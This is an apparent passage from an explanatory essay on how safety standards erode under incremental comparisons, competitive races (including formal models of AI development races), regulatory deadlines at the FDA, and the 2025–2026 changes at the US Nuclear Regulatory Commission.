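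Reviewers would be unlikely to detect any one of these steps. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, but only about 1,100 in each group to detect the whole rise from 1% to 2.6%. Comparing the newest device with the original is therefore far more informative than comparing it with its immediate predecessor.

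The risk doesn't have to rise at every step. If five of the ten devices were 10% riskier than their predicates and five were 10% safer, the last would be about 5% safer than the first. Many new devices improve on old ones, but the maker chooses the predicate and has a reason to choose one that is easy to match. A regulator can limit the accumulated risk by setting a fixed maximum or by periodically testing the latest device against the original. The same problem arises when AI companies judge a new model's risk by comparing it with competitors' models already on sale.

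NASA's reviewers compared burned O-rings with earlier burned O-rings, and the FDA's reviewers compare new devices with earlier ones. Each approval changes the point of comparison for the next, so no single decision looks like a breach. Each can have its own evidence and stated reasons, and so pass a test of openness that would catch a sudden rule change. To see how far the bar has fallen, someone has to go back to the original standard, which for the shuttle's joints allowed no burned O-rings.

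## How does competition between companies and countries lower the bar?

Boeing put new engines on the old 737 because a new Airbus was competing for its customers. Countries also compete for factories, ships and the lead in a technology, and a regulator that waits for more evidence may see the product sold abroad first. In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their safety standards because they fear falling behind, although all of them would prefer that everyone's standards stayed high.

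### The race as a game

Suppose two countries license the same dangerous technology, which is worth 100 in total. If their standards are equally strict, or equally lax, each country captures 50. If only one lowers its standard, its companies move faster and it captures 80, leaving 20 for the other. Each lowered standard also adds a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the whole value for both. On average, the countries can then expect:

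| | B keeps its standard | B lowers its standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its standard** | A 50, B 50 | A 18, B 72 |
| **A lowers its standard** | A 72, B 18 | A 40, B 40 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A gains by lowering its standard whatever B does, because it gets 72 instead of 50 if B keeps its standard and 40 instead of 18 if B lowers it. B reasons the same way, so both lower their standards and get 40 when they could have had 50.

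The dilemma disappears if each lowered standard adds more than a 37.5% chance of disaster. At 40%, for example, a country that lowered its standard alone could expect only 48, so neither country would do it. But at 35%, both would still lower their standards, and together they would face a 70% chance of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason similarly about advanced AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

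The payoffs in such a table are partly beliefs, so people can dispute them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that those who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that they have the payoffs wrong. They may overestimate the prize, and racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, restraint can serve a country's own interest.

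### A formal model of a dangerous race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to develop the first powerful AI, and notes that the model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

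The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

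s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

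| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowing less about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety, and a leader who knows that a rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the task was. AI companies now publish test scores with each release, which helps them see where they and their rivals stand.

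Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Every team in this model estimates the risk correctly and still chooses a dangerously low level of safety, so better information about p, the chance of harm, would not stop the race. The result depends on the assumptions that there is a single winner, that the race happens only once, and that fewer precautions always mean more speed. The last assumption can fail in practice, because carelessness can cause delays and cost money. Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the MAX than it had hoped to save by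 avoiding simulator training.

The model also has no regulator. One authority with power over every team could require complete safety. But if the teams are in different countries, each government sets the standard for its own team, and the governments are competing too.

Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds and the risk falls only on the player who develops unsafely, which gives that player more reason to be cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to share very large profits, so that a developer who loses the race is less badly off.

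*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two more studies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. Much as in the two-country example, the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. But they find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. This partly reverses the earlier finding about ignorance, because in a continuing race a firm can more safely hold back if it can see that its rival is doing the same. Regulators approve products year after year, so the continuing race is usually the better comparison.

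*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they reacted to what their opponent had just done. Their appetite for risk alone didn't explain their choices. The participants didn't risk a real disaster, but the result suggests that whoever is behind may feel the most pressure to lower safety standards. AI companies have cited competition as a reason for weakening their safety commitments.

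### Do governments really race downward?

In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), the law professor Richard Revesz challenged the theory that competition between American states makes their pollution rules too lax. He compared a state that wants a factory to a business that wants a customer. The state's residents get the jobs but also breathe the dirty air, so they have no reason to accept more pollution than the jobs are worth to them. A poor state may reasonably choose laxer rules than a rich one. Revesz also doubted that federal minimum standards would end the competition, because states could offer lower taxes or weaker workplace rules instead.

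His argument works only if the people who set the standard also bear the harm, and he accepted that pollution that crosses state borders was a different problem. A reactor accident or an unsafe ship can do much of its damage in countries that had no say in the approval.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described cases where competition raises standards. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and the state's market was too large for carmakers to abandon. Other states gained the right to adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national ones. Vogel called this the "California effect". Companies that already meet a strict standard may want it to spread, since it would burden their competitors too.

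The California effect requires a market that sellers can't do without and a rule that applies to the product wherever it was made. A rule about how a factory operates does much less to raise standards elsewhere, because the company can move the factory. Shipping is a good test of both theories because an owner can easily change which country regulates a ship, but the ship still needs ports.

### Flags of convenience

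A ship must follow the safety rules of the country where it is registered, whose flag it flies. In the twentieth century, Panama, Liberia and some other countries opened their registers to foreign owners, who could save on taxes and crews and often faced lighter supervision. Critics call these registers flags of convenience. The registers earn fees from each ship, and an unhappy owner can move to another flag, so the registers have the same reason to be lenient as the American bank regulator that courted fee-paying lenders. International treaties set common safety rules, but the flag country was mainly responsible for enforcing them. Many of these countries delegated the technical checks to private classification societies, which the shipowners chose and paid.

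The harm often fell outside the country that had registered the ship. In 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. The Amoco Cadiz, also registered in Liberia, was wrecked off Brittany in 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Revesz's main condition did not hold, because Liberia's register collected the fees and people in Brittany had to clean up the oil.

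European governments couldn't control foreign registers, so they used their authority over their own ports. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors check ships against the international treaties and can detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. The authorities share their results. Other regions later made similar agreements.

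The Paris group also began publishing white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detained their ships. Ships from poorly rated flags face more inspections, and repeat offenders can lose access to the group's ports. A careless register therefore exposes its customers to delays and extra expense. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registers, have spent years on the white list. Elizabeth DeSombre, in *Flagging Standards* (2006), describes the result as a race to the middle. Open registers raised their standards because others could exclude their ships, but many still had lower standards than the strictest traditional flags.

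Shipping became much safer over the same period. ITOPF, an organisation that advises on oil spills, counted about 25 large tanker spills a year in the 1970s and about two a year in the 2010s. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. Port inspections don't explain all of this improvement, because double hulls, satellite navigation and tougher liability laws also helped. *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, by Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008), provides more direct evidence on inspections. It used Swedish records and found that ships had fewer faults at their next inspection, though accidents may not fall by as much as faults do.

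Port inspectors also miss defects. They had examined the tanker Erika in the years before it broke in two off Brittany in 1999. Ships can avoid the strict ports altogether. Since Western countries restricted Russian oil exports in 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried the oil under the flags of countries with little capacity to supervise them, and some have falsely claimed a flag. These tankers trade with ports that accept them, so the threat of exclusion from European ports has little effect.

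### How pressure for speed became a deadline

Drug companies can't escape the FDA by moving to another country, because the United States is too valuable a market to give up. Pressure on the agency instead came from complaints about how long approval took. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Sam Peltzman concluded in 1974 that the 1962 amendments had greatly reduced the supply of effective new drugs, from an average of 43 a year in the decade before them to 16 in the decade after.

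Critics of the FDA complained of a "drug lag", in which medicines reached patients in Europe before those in the United States. Delay can also protect patients, as with thalidomide, which Europeans also got first. But FDA reviews averaged 29 months in the 1980s, and people with AIDS could not wait that long. After a 1988 protest at its headquarters, the agency gave AIDS drugs priority. Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations* reports that the FDA still approved only two more AIDS drugs by 1992, and that activists then pressed for more money for reviews.

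For decades, the FDA had refused to charge companies for reviews. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the agency's own history of the subject by Woodcock and Junod, says budget officials had proposed such fees since the 1950s. The agency replied that it worked for consumers, so the public should pay. In the 1960s the health secretary, John Gardner, called the fees "a highly regressive tax on food and drugs". The industry opposed them too. Under government policy at the time, the money would have gone to the Treasury, so the FDA had little to gain by accepting them.

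The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the Food and Drug Administration fees to spend on more reviewers, and promised companies and patients faster decisions. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Lagging Indicators* describes the law as partly a response to the perceived drug lag. A complaint that other countries approved drugs faster thus became a legal obligation on the regulator. Politicians have since set deadlines for the American nuclear regulator too.

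*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why the drug deadlines put so much pressure on the FDA. The agency had to review nine out of ten applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff. The deadlines also counteracted officials' usual fear of wrongly approving a drug, because anyone could see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a hasty approval might take years to appear, if it ever did.

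The deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the monthly chance of approval for drugs still under review. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

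### Were the rushed approvals less safe?

It is harder to show that the deadlines let dangerous drugs through. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn claimed that they did in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), which compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

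FDA officials disputed the finding the same year. The 2012 paper extended the analysis to 337 drugs and controlled for differences in the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline again did worse, with 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have run out of time for the final stages of review, when they settle the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks.

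Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported several clear errors in the data and objected that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had also signed the FDA's criticism in 2008, so both sides had taken positions before this exchange.

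An alternative explanation is that reviewers can approve simple drugs early but take until the deadline to review worrying ones. However, the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, some of which should have been even harder to review, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studies approvals around dates unrelated to a drug's difficulty, which helps separate the effect of rushing from that of the drug itself. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. American approvals also surged before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals before Lunar New Year. In the American and European data, drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, even after adjusting for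 disease and year. Drugs approved in December did not appear to be more complicated than others.

This supports the idea that hurried reviews are worse. It doesn't show that the 1992 law made American drugs more dangerous overall, because the holiday rushes happen without any legal deadline. The law also paid for more reviewers, and comparing drugs approved at different points in the review can't measure how much that helped. The safety figures leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but concede that faster approval could still do more good than harm if regulators are otherwise too cautious. Even then, they argue, it makes no sense to relax scrutiny only for drugs that happen to be under review at the end of a month or year. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving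 some drugs from busy periods a second review before they go on sale.

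## What happens to a standard when the government changes?

A new government can often weaken a standard it has inherited without changing the statute. It can appoint different people, shrink the agency's budget, issue new orders or punish fewer violations. These steps often take less effort than passing a new law, which Congress had to do to impose the drug-review deadlines of 1992.

### A law outlasts the majority that passed it

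The lawmakers who pass a statute may lose the next election, and their successors may not share their aims. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described this problem, now known as coalition drift, in 1989. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) explains that the new majority can repeal the statute but may find it easier to use hearings and budgets to make the agency carry out the old law differently. Cutting the inspection budget, which few voters notice, avoids the public argument about safety that a repeal would force.

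Lawmakers also worry about bureaucratic drift, in which officials pursue aims of their own. Horn and Shepsle saw a trade-off between the two dangers, because an agency that later politicians can't easily control is also hard for its creators to control. The law professor Jonathan Macey argued instead that a carefully designed agency can limit both.

Congress seems to expect coalition drift. MacDonald and McGrath studied laws from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress was more likely to give agencies a deadline for writing rules when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster under such governments, especially when they had a deadline. MacDonald and McGrath interpret this as a race to lock in policy before the next election. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) reports strong evidence from American trade laws between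 1890 and 1990 that legislators consider who may govern next when they decide how much freedom to give an agency.

These studies show that politicians act as if drift were a real danger, but they don't measure how much protection drift removes. The best current case for judging that is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has been rewriting most of its rules under a presidential deadline.

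### A second aim for the nuclear regulator

*House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) describes the ADVANCE Act as a law to modernize licensing and encourage advanced reactors. Congress passed the act in 2024 with support from both parties, and President Biden signed it. It requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The word "unnecessarily" left the commission to judge which limits were necessary.

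Less than a year later, on 23 May 2025, a different president, Donald Trump, signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He cited the ADVANCE Act as his authority for giving the NRC a mission that included "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The commission now had to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety, which raises B, the benefit of approving, in the decision rule. The law limits how far that can go, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may when it goes beyond that minimum.

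Trump's case was about false rejections. He wrote that 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, but only two authorized since then had entered commercial operation. He blamed the commission for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm done by other sources of energy, such as air pollution. That harm is real, and a regulator that ignores it will be too strict. But the count of reactors is weak evidence of false rejections, because utilities ordered almost none for decades after 1979, so the commission had few new applications to reject.

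The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It enforces these limits by requiring the NRC to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants. If a review continues after the fees reach the cap, the agency has to find the money elsewhere, so it has a financial reason to finish on time, as the FDA did. Trump also ordered staff cuts, though he allowed licensing teams to grow, and told the commission to complete a "wholesale revision" of its rules within 18 months, a period that ended on 23 November 2026.

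By then some of the changes were final, while the largest were still proposals:

| Change | Part of the bar affected | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits for licensing decisions | Who checks the evidence, and for how long | Ordered in May 2025 |
| Removal of a commissioner | Who checks the evidence | Done in June 2025 |
| Loss of experienced staff | Who checks the evidence | Under way, with further cuts proposed |
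| Fewer inspection hours | Enforcement after approval | Proposed |
| New security rules for plants | Written criterion | Proposed |
| No duty to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable | Written criterion | Proposed |
| Two broad overhauls of reactor rules | Mainly evidence and checking | Proposed |
| Use of earlier approvals by the Energy or War Department | Evidence required | Final |
| Faster contested hearings | Who checks the evidence | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
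| Narrower role for the safety advisory committee | Who checks the evidence | Issued, but due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |

Bills in Congress would change the remaining part of the standard, which is what it exempts. In November 2026 the House voted 397–2 for a bill that would take certain equipment for reprocessing spent fuel out of the legal definition of a nuclear production facility. Another bill, which passed 394–3, would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a final license. According to Keith, supporters say this could save more than a year without removing any safety requirement. But refusing a license is more expensive once a plant is half built, much as the FAA's rejection of the lightning protection on Boeing's wings was more expensive because Boeing had already finished 40 sets.

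Those votes complicate the coalition drift explanation. The 2024 majority also wanted faster licensing, and many of its members still supported it in 2026. The change of president instead affected how far the executive went with a law that both parties had written in general terms.

### Fewer people to do the checking

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under Biden. Hanson said he was given no cause, although the statute allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The dismissal didn't itself change any safety rule, but the remaining commissioners now knew they could lose their jobs too, and an outsider can't tell how much that affected their votes.

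The agency also lost staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high departures and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. Such losses take longer to reverse than an order, which a new president can withdraw in a day, because training an experienced reviewer takes years.

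Inspections of existing plants may shrink too. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, describes an internal document that proposed a 40% cut in annual inspection hours. The cut would not affect the two resident inspectors at most plants, and the industry has a strong safety record and its own safety group. But an NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the commission, compared the risk of political influence to the failures before Fukushima. The comparison is a fair warning about weak oversight, though nobody has shown that an American plant has a known, uncorrected danger like the one at Fukushima.

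### Radiation limits without a duty to go lower

The NRC proposed two large changes on 1 July 2026: a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and the end of a radiation rule about 50 years old. On 11 September it made a further proposal, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes as an overhaul of both licensing and oversight. According to Newsroom America, this proposal would cut requirements that the NRC considers outdated and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility.

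*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that the radiation rule has two parts. Doses to workers and the public must stay below fixed limits, and operators must also reduce doses further, to levels "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The second duty is based on the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The proposal would keep the fixed limits but remove the duty to go below them.

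Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) gives the main limits as 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. A whole-body CT scan delivers about 1 rem. Companies could also ask for permission to expose some workers to 10 rem in a single year, if those workers received no more than 25 rem over five years, which is still an average of 5 rem a year. The NRC expects companies to use this extension sparingly, for jobs such as refueling.

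The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit and a second rule telling people to drive as slowly as they reasonably could, which would leave drivers unsure what speed was legal. The NRC also argues that ALARA led to inconsistent enforcement and to spending with no meaningful safety benefit, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that she was comfortable relying on fixed numbers instead. She would accept a dose of 10 rem occasionally, but not every year.

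Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objected that ALARA had helped bring exposures down to very low levels. Without it, companies would have less reason to keep them there. He told Reuters that the rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). His organization had also criticized a June proposal on plant security, saying it would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists.

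Suppose a company has 1,000 workers who receive an average of 0.1 rem a year, and that without ALARA the average rises to 0.5 rem. Everyone is still far below the limit of 5 rem. A standard estimate under the linear model is about 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem, so the extra 0.4 rem per worker would cause 0.2 deaths for each year of work, or one death every five years. About 400 of the 1,000 workers would develop cancer anyway, so nobody could identify the extra case. As with useless drugs, the harm would cause no scandal to make Congress restore the old rule.

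Trump had called the linear model flawed and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC considered a system based entirely on such limits, with a dose below which radiation would count as safe, but rejected it for lack of scientific support, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It kept the linear model because little new evidence had appeared since its last review of the model, between 2015 and 2021. Keeping the model may also help the rule survive in court.

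But this makes the proposal harder to defend as learning. If every dose carries some risk, dropping the duty to reduce doses is harmless only if doses don't rise. Nieh said the agency was "not lowering the bar on our safety standards", and he expected few changes at existing reactors. He also said designers of new reactors would use the rule when choosing shielding and materials. If they save money by using less shielding, doses will rise. The commission could reasonably decide that the savings justify a small extra risk, but if it adopts the rule without saying so and doses rise, the change will be erosion.

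### Designs that another department has approved

The first major reactor rule the NRC finalized under the order lets companies use evidence from government demonstration projects. The commission proposed it on 2 April 2026, received 136 comments and announced the final version on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* adds a third way for a company with a new type of reactor to show that its safety features work. The company can point to an earlier authorization of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It must explain how that authorization satisfies the NRC's own rules and address any differences from the earlier review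 in design, site, hazards or assumptions.

Trump's order had gone further, calling for the NRC to look only at new risks from commercial use and not revisit those the other departments had already addressed. Commenters feared the loss of independent civilian review. They pointed out that military data might be classified and that the departments might accept different levels of risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy were among the skeptics, while the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the rule. FedScoop reports that the NRC responded by adding a passage clarifying that applicants must still meet every requirement. The NRC also stated that the rule doesn't hand its work to another department or let it skip its own review.

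As written, the final rule therefore makes a modest change to the evidence required. Data from a reactor that has run can be better than a calculation, and ignoring it would waste time. The danger is that short-staffed reviewers with 18 months to decide will be tempted to trust a colleague's earlier approval, especially if they can't see all the data behind that approval. The route resembles the 510(k) comparison for medical devices, except that comparison with an older reactor doesn't replace the NRC's safety requirements.

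On 23 November the commission issued final, voluntary guidance on how to use the new route. The draft had drawn 56 comments (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The House has also passed a bill that would require the Energy Department to disclose more about certain nuclear facilities it authorizes. If it becomes law, outsiders will be better able to judge whether the NRC should rely on an earlier approval.

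### Less time for outside challengers

States, local groups and other affected parties can challenge a nuclear license in a contested hearing before a panel of judges. New rules for these hearings, published on 3 November, are the biggest change to NRC procedure since 2004, according to National Law Review (2026). They sort cases into three tracks. The NRC expects cases on the fastest track to finish in under six months, and those on the other two in about 11 to 13.5 months.

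Challengers lose some information as well as time. NRC staff no longer have to give participants the set of documents called a hearing file. Anyone who raises a new issue after a set date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. Challengers must also name the legal requirement behind each objection, which seems reasonable because the judges need to know which rule the applicant may have broken.

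The commission dropped two harsher proposals. One would have limited representation by people who aren't lawyers, and the other would have made challengers argue their whole case before the judges agreed to hear it. The commission also kept the same test for who may bring a challenge. Outsiders still have a real chance to contest an application, but they have less time to find a flaw in something the company may have spent years preparing.

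### A smaller job for the safety committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a group of outside experts, established by law in 1957, who review reactor safety for the commission. Trump ordered the NRC to reduce it to the minimum that the law requires. The commission issued a rule to do so on 17 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) lists what the committee would lose:

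- automatic review of applications to renew a reactor's license;
- its review of the NRC's safety research every three years;
- its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.

Its reviews would also leave out physical security and emergency planning beyond the plant. The commission could still ask it to study any of these subjects. The rule requires at least seven members, and nine served over the past year.

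Nieh said the change would focus the experts on new and important safety questions, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. There is a good case for the change, because a committee that spends a month on a routine renewal has less time for a reactor cooled by something other than water, which few American reviewers have dealt with.

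But routine cases aren't always safe. Nilsen puts the average age of American plants at about 42 years, so license renewals are decisions about how well old equipment will last. The NRC estimates that the rule would save less than $400,000 a year, so the argument for it depends almost entirely on saving time. Until now, the 90-day right has let the experts raise a danger that the commission hadn't asked about and expect an answer. Under the new rule, they would lose that right and depend more on the commission to ask about the right dangers.

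The NRC used a fast procedure meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. If it receives significant objections by 17 December, the rule won't take effect as planned on 1 February 2027. The House has passed a bill that would write the narrower role into law, making it harder for a later commission to reverse.

### Is the nuclear bar lower?

The NRC defends its final rules by saying that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before. This is correct for the written criterion. The October rule doesn't allow a more dangerous reactor, and the hearing rule doesn't change what a reactor must withstand. Supporters add that the old process was slower and more expensive than safety required. If so, a faster process could give the same protection and let clean power plants open sooner.

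That defence leaves out the other parts of the bar. The same requirement gives less protection if reviewers have less experience and less time, and if fewer outsiders look for what they missed. Each change may be small, but the effects compound. As a hypothetical example, suppose the NRC's reviewers, the advisory committee and a public challenger each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, independently of one another. All three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. If each missed it 30% of the time, all three would miss it in 2.7% of cases, more than three times as often. This is why critics worry about the combination of changes even where a single rule looks harmless.

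There is no evidence yet that the new process has let through an unsafe reactor. By late November, the hearing rule had not been applied to any case, and the largest changes were still proposals. Trump announced his aims openly, and the commission changed some rules after hearing objections, which is more than happened when standards drifted at NASA. The loss of senior staff during a wholesale rewrite of the rules is the hardest part to defend, because nobody has offered evidence that reactors need less expert review now than they did in 2024.

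### What the Supreme Court changed

Congress had long tried to protect regulators from a sudden change of direction by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. Under for-cause protection, a president could remove a commissioner only for a reason stated in law, such as neglect of duty, not for a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

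In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities". She sued, and a lower court ruled for her. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that her protection from removal was unconstitutional. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that the FTC uses this power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and imposes penalties. The Court concluded that FTC commissioners are therefore the president's subordinates, and he may remove them at will.

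The argument for the ruling is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the officials who use the president's power must answer to him. Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide on "the merits" and the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that the ruling also weakens the requirement for members from both parties, because a president can dismiss his opponents and leave their seats empty.

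The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, it let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the bank's board while her case continued. The majority thought the bank probably didn't exercise executive power in the relevant sense and stressed its unusual history. The ruling was interim, and the president may still try to remove Cook for cause if she first gets notice and a chance to respond.

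The *Slaughter* decision was about the FTC, so it didn't directly settle the NRC's position. But the dissent named the NRC among the agencies affected, and DLA Piper considers the NRC's protection vulnerable. The NRC also writes rules, grants licenses and punishes violations, so it would be hard to argue that the agency exercises no executive power.

Letting the president remove NRC members at will would speed up coalition drift. The commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, one of which ends each June. Suppose a president takes office in January and three of the five members oppose him. If nobody leaves early, he has to wait between 5 and 29 months for the first opponent's term to end. With the power to remove members at will, he could dismiss all three on his first day. But the commission needs three members for a quorum, so it couldn't act until the Senate confirmed at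 least one replacement.

Agencies retain some independence. Congress still writes the statute, the Senate still confirms commissioners, and an agency must still explain its rules well enough to satisfy a court. The NRC's experts also retain some influence. Two days after *Slaughter*, the commission kept the linear model of radiation risk that Trump had called unsound. But commissioners can no longer count on keeping their jobs after such a disagreement. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations (*Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

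### When a new government raises the bar

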